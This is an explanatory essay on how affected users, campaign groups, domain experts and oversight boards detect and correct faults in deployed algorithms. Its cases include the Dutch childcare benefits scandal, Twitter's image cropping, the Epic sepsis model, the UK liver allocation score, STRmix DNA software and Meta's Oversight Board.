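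The developers built the model by comparing old applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. One factor that raised the score was not being a Dutch citizen. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who could see the score but not the reasons for it. The authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected that family.

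The rules applied after selection caused much of the harm. The authority could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment to the nursery. If parents labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, the authority automatically recorded intent or gross negligence, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families had received larger refunds, so they owed more. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which seems fair. A wrong flag would have done far less harm if the official who opened the file had simply asked for the missing signature.

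### Why the complaints failed

*Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes how Leysner, a student with three young children, received a tax bill for over €100,000. She told herself it was "a big mistake". That was a sensible guess, because nobody can tell from a single bill whether an official has made an error or a model is treating thousands of people the same way.

The tax authority didn't tell parents that a model had selected them. When they asked what they had done wrong, it often didn't answer, and often refused to let them see their files. The authority took two years to deal with their complaints. Parents could dispute the debt, but those who didn't know about the model couldn't claim that it had discriminated against them.

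As Amnesty International reads European data protection law, people have a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when no human takes part in the decision. This gave the right to the wrong families. Those with low scores had it because the system approved their applications automatically. Those with high scores didn't, because an official had looked at their applications, even though the official didn't know the reasons for the score either.

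Parents also went to bodies outside the tax authority:

| Body | What it heard | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | The cases of 232 families | Strongly criticised the tax authority in August 2017 and recommended compensation, which the government ignored |
| Data Protection Authority | Parents' concerns, from 2017 | Began investigating in 2019 and reported in July 2020 |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Complaints over several years | Began investigating only after a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 |

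These bodies failed for different reasons. The Ombudsman acted early but could only make recommendations, and a separate investigation of the model didn't uncover how it used nationality. The Data Protection Authority could issue binding decisions but started two years late, and it says the tax authority repeatedly misled it. A council office that waits for five similar cases might have too few complaints to act on, but the Ombudsman had enough, involving 232 families, and still couldn't inspect the model.

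The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. No one officially established that citizenship affected the scores until July 2020, seven years after the model was introduced.

### What Amnesty established

The main contribution of Amnesty International's report was a legal argument. The Data Protection Authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, but it didn't regard nationality in general as a direct stand-in for ethnicity. Amnesty argued that what matters under human rights law is how people are treated, whatever the data field is called and whatever the operator intended, and that the model amounted to racial profiling. The report was published after the government had fallen, so it didn't detect the harm, and Amnesty didn't test the model or count errors in case files.

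The government replied that taking citizenship into account didn't make nationality a risk factor. This is a weak defence, since the model raised people's scores for not having Dutch nationality. However, Amnesty doesn't estimate how many families would have escaped selection if the model had ignored citizenship. Officials also used nationality independently of the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, for example, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The evidence that the model treated people unequally is strong, but it doesn't show how much of the harm to minority families the model caused.

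By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. The compensation didn't cover discrimination by the model, and the government declined to ban nationality from risk profiles altogether. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

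### Everyday algorithm auditing

The parents couldn't see the model's scores or run it again with different details. Users of a website can often do both, and some of them investigate. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, defining it as the ways users detect, understand or question a system's problematic behaviour while using it in daily life. Typically a user notices something odd and tells others, and they suggest and test explanations. The operator sometimes responds, but many of these audits end before that.

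The argument for relying on users is that they run into situations the developers didn't think of. One product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias, the kinds it had in mind, in software that writes captions for images. After launch, the team learned that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases. In one, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon, into congratulations. They examined four cases closely:

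| System | What users suspected | Was it confirmed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's image cropping, 2020 | It favours white faces | Yes, by Twitter's own later study | Twitter promised to rely less on the model |
| Twitter's image cropping, 2019 | It crops out women's heads | Not in a small later test | Hardly anyone joined in |
| Yelp's review filter, from 2011 | It hides good reviews of businesses that refuse to buy advertising | No | Many lawsuits, none successful |
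| Booking.com's hotel ratings | The worst possible review still scores 2.5 out of 10 | Yes | Little publicity, but the site later lowered the minimum to 1 |

The Yelp complaint attracted a great deal of attention although it was never proved, while few people heard about the Booking.com fault, which anyone could reproduce. Shen and colleagues suggest this was because business owners on Yelp stood to lose income and had a Yelp forum where they could compare their experiences. Booking.com's guests had nowhere to talk to each other, so they put their warnings in their hotel reviews.

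These cases show that users can find faults, but not how often they do. The researchers started with well-known cases and searched the news for more, so they were unlikely to come across a user who noticed something and got no reply. "Everyday user" is also a loose description, since the list includes Joy Buolamwini, a specialist who could follow up with a formal test, which most users can't do.

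### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used a model to choose which part of a large picture to show in a small preview. The model scored each point in the picture by how likely people were to look there first, then positioned the crop around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of himself, a white man, beside a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him. When he swapped the two sides, the preview still showed only him.

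Other users began testing too. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that his red tie might be the reason, so the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. That ruled out the tie, but a test with two politicians can't show how the model treats Black and white people in general.

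Twitter had checked its image cropping for bias before launch. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* describes a test that placed two faces from different groups side by side in random order. The company admitted it should have published its method at the time. According to Engadget, Twitter said after the first complaints that its earlier checks hadn't shown racial or gender bias. It promised to look again, and in May 2021 it released the results and the code, which it announced in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

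The new study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), was larger and used photos of 2,788 celebrities, sorted into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, the researchers joined two random photos side by side, recorded which person the model picked, and repeated this 10,000 times. The model picked white women over Black men in 63.5% of pairs. Engadget reports that it favoured women by 8% and white people by 4% overall. The researchers measured these overall preferences as the distance from an even split, so 4% means the model picked the white person about 54 times in 100.

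Users had little chance of measuring a preference that small. One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photos, which was much more careful than posting single examples, but the margin of error was still about ten percentage points either way. A tester would need about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a split of 54 to 46, and about 105 pairs to have the same chance of detecting the larger gap between white women and Black men.

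The user's 92 trials had instead favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues think this may be because the user's pictures had a plain white background, against which darker skin stands out, while most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. When the researchers scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. They call the explanation speculative. If it's right, the user and the company both reported their results correctly, and a platform full of photos with dark backgrounds would still have left out Black people more often.

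The study didn't confirm the complaint that the model focused on women's bodies. Among 100 photos of women and 100 of men, the crop missed the head in at most three photos of each group, usually because of a number on a sports shirt or a badge. That is some evidence against the complaint, but the sample was small and each photo showed one person. The picture that prompted the complaint showed two women and two men, and the preview cut off only the women's heads. The larger test couldn't settle the matter either, because it recorded only which person the model picked, so a crop centred on a woman's chest would have counted as picking her.

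Yee and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, recommended dropping this kind of automatic cropping and giving users more control. They argued that equal percentages wouldn't remove the harm, because a machine would still decide how people appear in their own posts. The users' statistics were weak, but their suspicion was correct, and their complaints led the company to repeat a test it had thought was finished.

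### Users as auditors in controlled studies

Real cases do not show what users would find if asked to look for harms. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that users might do better than specialists because an auditor without the relevant cultural knowledge may not know where to look or may not recognise a harm. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how users search for harms, using diaries, group workshops and interviews in which people thought aloud as they searched. People's experience of prejudice strongly influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. They also benefited from discussing the results with others.

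Someone who has experienced a particular stereotype will think of testing for it, but may not think of testing for one aimed at other people. This is a reason to recruit users with different backgrounds, and recruiting more people may not be enough to achieve that.

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining a widely used model that rates how toxic online comments are. Each participant rated a small number of comments. The tool used these ratings to predict how the participant would rate thousands more, and showed where the model's ratings probably differed. The participants found problems that formal audits had already reported, but also some that had received little attention. For instance, the model missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups now use for themselves.

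The tool is useful because nobody has time to rate thousands of comments, but much of a participant's evidence then consists of the tool's guesses about her opinion. People also differ about what counts as toxic, so her disagreement with the model doesn't always mean the model is wrong. An operator could reasonably ask whether others in the same group agree with her. A study with 17 participants can show that ordinary users can find neglected problems, but not what share of their reports would be confirmed on checking.

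### Collecting reports from travellers and drivers

A campaign group can ask for reports instead of waiting for users to find each other. The Algorithmic Justice League did this with its scorecards on airport face scans, in which 99% of travellers said nobody had told them aloud that they could opt out.

Those travellers were volunteers, but that alone is unlikely to explain so high a figure. Even if travellers who weren't told were ten times as likely to send in a scorecard as those who were, the true share who weren't told would still be about 91%. This assumes that people remembered correctly and didn't miss an announcement in a noisy queue.

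Most results from volunteers are less lopsided. If only 20% of travellers weren't told, the same tenfold difference would mean they filed about 71% of the reports. Volunteers' reports are also poor evidence for comparing groups, because one group may be more willing than another to report a failed scan. The League's scorecards are therefore better evidence about whether staff explain the opt-out than they would be about the scanners' accuracy.

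*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which lets an algorithm vary fares and pay from trip to trip. Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and trade union organisers on the study, using records the drivers had pooled. After the change, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for work, Uber kept a larger share of the fare, and drivers' pay became harder to predict.

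With so many trips, the fall in pay is unlikely to be due to chance. The records also cover each driver's earlier trips, so the comparison doesn't require volunteers to have the same pay as other drivers. But drivers whose pay had fallen more than most may have been more likely to volunteer, and 1.5 million trips by 258 people are less informative than the same number by 10,000. A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the effects of the new pricing from those of other changes at the time, such as more drivers competing for work. Such changes are less likely to explain the finding about Uber's share than the one about waiting times, because Uber sets both the fare and the driver's pay.

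### How often companies involve affected people

Guidance on AI increasingly tells operators to consult the people their systems affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty. Twenty-six wanted participation to shift some decision-making power to affected people. Only 15 recommended it as a way for the public to scrutinise and monitor systems, for example by collecting regular feedback after launch or letting affected people trigger an official investigation.

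They then surveyed 130 people who build AI, asking most questions about one particular system:

| Group | System affects them | Developers involved them |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

At most one in seven of the systems that affect the public had any public involvement, even assuming that every developer who involved the public was working on such a system. For affected people who aren't users, the upper limit is about one in three. Whether a system affected a group made no significant difference to whether developers involved that group. Developers mostly consulted typical users (58%), and the usual methods were prototype and usability testing.

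The survey covers involvement during development, so it doesn't measure how often affected people take part after launch. That rate is probably not much higher, since a company that has never spoken to the people its system affects is unlikely to have set up a way to hear from them later. The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the sample overrepresents people who favour participation, in which case ordinary practice would be worse than the survey suggests.

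The reason may be commercial. Eight of the ten developers interviewed said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One, who had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". If that attitude is common, affected people need publicity as well as evidence, and the Booking.com guests would have had trouble getting publicity.

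Most of the work therefore falls on the people who have been harmed, often when they are least able to do it. Over her nine-year ordeal, Leysner suffered depression and burnout and separated from her children's father. A parent with a large debt had to prove her innocence to an authority that wouldn't tell her what she was accused of, whereas business owners could at least argue about Yelp on the company's own forum.

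Amnesty International proposes that governments publish a register of the algorithms they use, with their purpose, data and known risks, and create an oversight body that can receive complaints and impose penalties. With such a register, the parents' lawyers could have found out in 2013 that a model existed, but not which parents it had selected. Amnesty therefore also wants governments to explain decisions made with algorithms to the people concerned, even when an official has been involved.

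## Validation by subject matter experts

In external validation, experts in the field compare a deployed model's outputs with what happened to thousands of people, using data the developer did not choose. For example, they can check whether hospital software misjudged patients' risk of a dangerous infection, because doctors learn later who fell ill. Patients can't tell this themselves, whereas travellers know whether anyone told them they could opt out of a face scan. The experts need individual records but not the model's code. Many of them work for a hospital that uses the model, so they are independent of the company that sold it but not always of the operator.

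### Sensitivity and AUC in eight patients

Suppose a model scores eight patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The three who go on to develop it scored 9, 6 and 3, and the other five scored 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The hospital alerts doctors to any score of 6 or more, so they receive alerts for the patients who scored 9, 7 and 6.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here two out of three, or 67%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 3, sensitivity rises to 100%, but false alarms increase from one to three.

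The AUC, the measure used earlier for suicide risk models, doesn't depend on the threshold. Pairing each patient who develops sepsis with each who doesn't gives 15 pairs. The sepsis patient with a score of 9 outranks all five patients who don't develop it, the one with 6 outranks four, and the one with 3 outranks two. The model therefore orders 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.73. Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. An AUC of 0.63 means the model orders 63% of such pairs correctly, not that it is right about 63% of patients.

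### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems sells medical records software to American hospitals and offers prediction models with it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted its first sepsis model, which calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which about one in eight involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709. Random alerts for 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by much.

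Doctors had already treated most of the patients the model correctly identified. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each patient it might have helped.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. A statistician with no hospital experience could have calculated the AUC just as well, but might not have realised that an alert is of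 little use once the patient is on antibiotics.

Epic disputed the findings. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients. Epic's point about false alarms is fair, since a higher threshold would reduce them, but the model would then miss more than two-thirds of cases. The researchers' threshold was also within Epic's recommended range, and changing it would not have raised the AUC. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

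The sepsis model also performed worse than Epic reported at hospitals outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled 11 sets of results for the model, nine of them from outside Michigan, and got an AUC of 0.65. The highest of the 11 was 0.72, below the bottom of Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites a wider set of published evaluations, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic's own figures aren't always too high. For its model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, Patel and colleagues found an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 average of Epic's results.

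### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after each had switched to the new model. The old model kept running in the background, so the team could compare the two on the same patients. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. Singh and the lead author, Andrew Wong, had worked on the critical study of 2021, which makes the favourable result more convincing. The team also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major disparities beyond those explained by differences in sepsis rates.

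The new model is still hard to use well. Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need one of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overload its nurses with alerts. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours.

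The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model catches about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70). Hospitals differ in how fast they draw and process blood, so the same software can miss more patients in one emergency department than in another. Someone who knows how the department works is more likely to think of this difference.

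The redesign dealt with several published criticisms, including the old model's use of antibiotic orders as an input, so outside validation probably influenced it. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the old model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. Michigan relied on the old model for alerts until November 2024, over three years after its own researchers had published their results. Wong and colleagues showed that the new model predicts better, but they didn't measure whether fewer patients die with it.

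### How many hospitals check their models

With results this uneven, a hospital needs to test a model on its own patients. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, published figures in 2025 from a survey of hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI built into their records software. Those hospitals reported the following checks:

| Check | On at least some models | On all or most models | Respondent didn't know |
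|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals checking all or most models for accuracy had risen from 63% a year earlier, and the share checking them for bias had risen from 44%. Hospitals described their own work, and nobody verified their answers. About half of the hospitals didn't reply, and those that neglect monitoring may have been less willing to answer, although ONC weighted the results to account for which types of hospital responded. Respondents could also tick the same box for a thorough study or a brief look at a dashboard.

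Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local checks. They are also less likely to employ people who could do a study like Michigan's, so their patients depend more on the vendor's figures or on research done elsewhere.

Use of AI has since grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write up notes from recorded consultations. Their figures don't show whether checking kept pace. Written notes are also harder to check than sepsis scores, because someone has to compare each note with what the doctor and patient said.

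In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certificate for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring and validation. The certificate is voluntary, according to HIT Consultant. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence on how well such monitoring works in routine care.

### When cost stands in for illness

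A hospital can check a model's accuracy and still miss harm if it checks against the wrong outcome. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a typical one that affected millions of people, comparing its risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

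The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill she was. Suppose two women have the same four chronic diseases. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and can't take time off work, so her care costs $7,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second woman lower for help, although she may need it more. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, but a comparison of predicted and actual bills would have found little wrong.

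Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took the findings to the manufacturer, which, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, with health measured by the number of active chronic conditions. It reduced the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth.

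This is one of the clearest cases of experts finding both a fault and its cause, and of a company cooperating, but it is less clear that patients benefited. The reduction applies to a new version that the researchers and the company built together, and each health system would still have to install it and give the extra help to different people. Calling it a correction would require data on who received help before and after the change.

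### Choosing who gets a liver

In Britain, patients and doctors have questioned a score that decides who is offered a donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* has matched livers from deceased donors to adults across the whole country since 2018, with the aim of gaining more years of life and reducing deaths on the waiting list. Its Transplant Benefit Score combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor. Roughly, it works like this:

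score = expected days alive in the next five years with the transplant − expected days alive in those years without it

Researchers modelled the score with the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, adding synthetic data where they needed it. Older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures, but the median predictions differed greatly:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
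|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The scheme counts survival only up to five years (1,826 days), so no patient can be credited with gaining more than that. For example, a hypothetical 30-year-old might live another 2.4 years without a transplant and 25 with one, while a 65-year-old might live 0.7 years without and ten with. Over their whole lives, the younger patient would gain 22.6 years and the older one 9.3. Within the five-year limit, the younger patient gains only 2.6 years and the older one 4.3, so the older one gets the liver. The scheme's designers set the limit because they lacked longer-term data, but it works against the aim of gaining as many years of life as possible.

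There is also a good case for the score. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants didn't get worse. If older patients die sooner without a transplant, giving them priority saves people who can't wait. The Edinburgh modelling compares predictions with other predictions, so it shows how the score ranks people but not whether younger patients really live for 861 days without a transplant. This is hard to check because patients who receive livers leave the waiting list, so nobody sees how long they would have survived on it.

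Seven patient groups responded to an official review of the scheme in April 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they asked for independent experts to review the calculation, for its weighting of age to be reconsidered, and for the score to account for quality of life. One patient who had waited over three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." A score based on survival counts a year spent too ill to work the same as a healthy year, and a statistician could validate its predictions for years without seeing this as a fault. The groups accepted that quality of life is hard to compare between diseases.

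NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates used to calculate the score in October 2022, and the patient groups describe an adjustment after monitoring revealed an unintended effect on people with liver cancer. In 2025 its statisticians were helping to evaluate and carry out changes arising from the review. A longer time limit would answer part of the complaint about age. Better survival data can inform, but not settle, the moral question of whether the next liver should go to the person closest to death or the one with the most years to gain.

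### DNA software that met the standard

Forensic scientists have a written standard for validating software, and it shows how an audit can satisfy experts without establishing what a court most needs to know. Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people, and laboratories analyse them with statistical software that produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. STRmix, one of the two leading products, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its makers.

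Each American laboratory must validate the software before using it on real cases. The ASB 018 standard, published in 2020, sets out what this validation should cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five validation reports on STRmix, from four laboratories, with this standard. All five could pass as compliant, but no laboratory used the errors it found to specify which kinds of sample the software shouldn't be used for.

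That limit matters in court, where federal judges have excluded STRmix-type evidence in two cases because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In another case, a judge treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence. A defendant whose DNA is allegedly in a degraded mixture from five people, two of them related, needs to know how often the software is wrong about such mixtures. The five reports measured accuracy, as the standard defines it, only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest.

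The standard directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" errors by the analyst, but it doesn't require them to set an acceptable error rate in advance. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though it hadn't stated beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

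The validations also left out some of the human work. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample. In New York's tests, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, which caused some of the software's errors. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst on a real case doesn't have. The New York laboratory stated in its report that a trained analyst would spot and correct certain bad results, but it hadn't tested this.

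Jin and colleagues interpreted each requirement as leniently as possible, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Three of the five were written before the standard existed. About a hundred such reports probably exist, but only these five were in the public repository, so they may not be typical. The study is good evidence that the standard permits weak validation, but it doesn't show that STRmix is unreliable or that anyone was wrongly convicted.

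### Where experts have blind spots

Experts are useful mainly because they know the right answer or can find it, but their own habits can shape that answer. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and the patient had received at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every doctor overlooked would count as healthy, and the model's failure to flag her would count as correct. Alerts might also prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics for flagged patients, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, so this effect was probably small. A better but slow check would be to have several doctors read a random sample of records, including those of patients nobody treated.

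People who use a tool every day can also come to see its usual mistakes as normal. The DNA reports described wrong results as "not unexpected" or "non-intuitive", and none called an error unacceptable. An analyst who has seen hundreds of odd results may well be right that most are harmless, but a defendant needs to know whether the result in her own case is one of the harmful ones.

Some experts have an interest in the result. Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that ESR, the organisation behind STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files for the validation, and the laboratories used a report template from STRmix's developers. On the other side of the dispute, two of Jin's co-authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. That work gives them a professional stake, but it also let them examine dozens of validation studies that the public never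 sees.

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards bodies write their rules with people who don't run the software, particularly defence lawyers. Laboratory staff want rules flexible enough to fit their existing work, while defence lawyers want to know when the software fails and would probably have asked for the missing limits.

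## The records of oversight boards

An expert who validates software can publish a study, but a standing board may also be able to question the operator and order a change. Meta's Oversight Board has probably published the fullest record of such work. It took its first cases in October 2020 and reviews how Meta applies its content rules on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes its members as 21 human rights experts and notes that machines now make most moderation decisions. As a result, the board, which Meta created to protect free expression, now supervises classifiers and image-matching software.

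### Who appoints and pays the Board

Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs, then picked the other founding members jointly with them. A committee of the Board now selects new members, and trustees formally appoint them. Meta appoints the trustees, who can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Members' pay doesn't depend on how they rule. Any change to the charter needs Meta's agreement.

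Meta funds the Board through a trust. It can't take back money it has paid in, but it decides how much to add. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the earlier commitments at $130 million at launch and $150 million in 2022, and the latest at $13 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Carozza says the new money secures its work through 2028. But in April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Platformer's sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board.

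The trust therefore protects the Board from losing this year's budget over an unwelcome ruling, but not from getting a smaller grant next time. Control over publication is the strongest of the four aspects of the Board's independence. Meta may check a decision for personal data before release but cannot otherwise edit it.

### From an appeal to a recommendation

The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) set out how a complaint about one post can lead to a change in Meta's systems:

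1. A user who has lost an appeal to Meta has 15 days to take the post to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
2. A committee of the Board chooses a few cases, giving priority to those that could guide later decisions.
3. Meta supplies the post, its history and the reasons for its decision. A panel decides the case, and the whole Board can comment on the draft.
4. Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post as the Board directs, unless doing so could break the law.
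5. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to any recommendations, which it is free to reject.

The Oversight Board's decision is binding only for the post under review. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether acting on them is feasible. If a classifier has wrongly removed 10,000 different pictures, a binding decision about one of them restores only that picture, and the other 9,999 depend on a non-binding recommendation.

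The Board can't hear cases about WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram private messages, Marketplace listings, or posts that Meta removed because of a legal obligation. It can ask for more information than the standard case file contains, but Meta may refuse if it considers the information unnecessary, technically difficult to provide, or legally sensitive. The charter gives the Board no power to order Meta to retrain a classifier or change how it ranks posts.

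The choice of cases also limits what the record can show. Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook’s Oversight Board Releases Annual Report Calling For More Transparency From Company* counts 14 rulings against Facebook among the Board's first 20 on content removal. The Board looks for difficult and important cases, so this 70% is not Facebook's overall error rate. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of Meta's decisions.

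### The breast cancer post

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture to Instagram for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It had a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. Facebook, as Meta was then called, allowed nudity for this purpose, but its nudity classifier did not take account of the words "Breast Cancer" on the picture and removed the post without human involvement. The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Board.

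Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had selected the case and the user had lost the whole campaign month. It then asked the Board to drop the case because the two sides no longer disagreed. It also argued that the Board should look at the outcome, not at whether a machine or a person had produced it. In the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, the panel refused to drop the case and examined the automation. If the panel had agreed, Facebook could have ended any awkward case by restoring a single post, while the classifier went on removing others.

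The Board recommended that Facebook get better at detecting text on images, tell users when a machine had removed their post, and let them appeal to a human in certain cases. In July 2021, Meta introduced better detection of text about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), over 30 days in early 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the earlier system would have removed.

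This is one of the better-documented corrections by any outside supervisor. Facebook learned of the error only through the Board's case, and probably wouldn't have fixed the classifier so soon otherwise. But Meta did the measurement itself and counted posts sent for review, so reviewers may still have removed some of the 2,500, rightly or wrongly. Meta's figure also doesn't show how many harmless posts about breast cancer the classifier still removed.

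### The cartoon in the image bank

Software can also multiply a human mistake. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that its reviewers have judged, and software removes copies of banned images. One reviewer wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to such a bank, and the software removed it across the platform. The Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

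So Meta agreed with its users about 211 times that the cartoon was allowed, while its software kept removing it. Like the council that repays 60 delivery riders without changing its model, Meta corrected individual cases without fixing the cause. It had the evidence without outside help. Even if reviewers granted half of all appeals at random, an image would win its first ten appeals only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). A rule that sent any image back to a reviewer once it had won its first ten appeals would have caught the cartoon. The rule would also have raised some false alarms, but each would have required only a second look at a picture.

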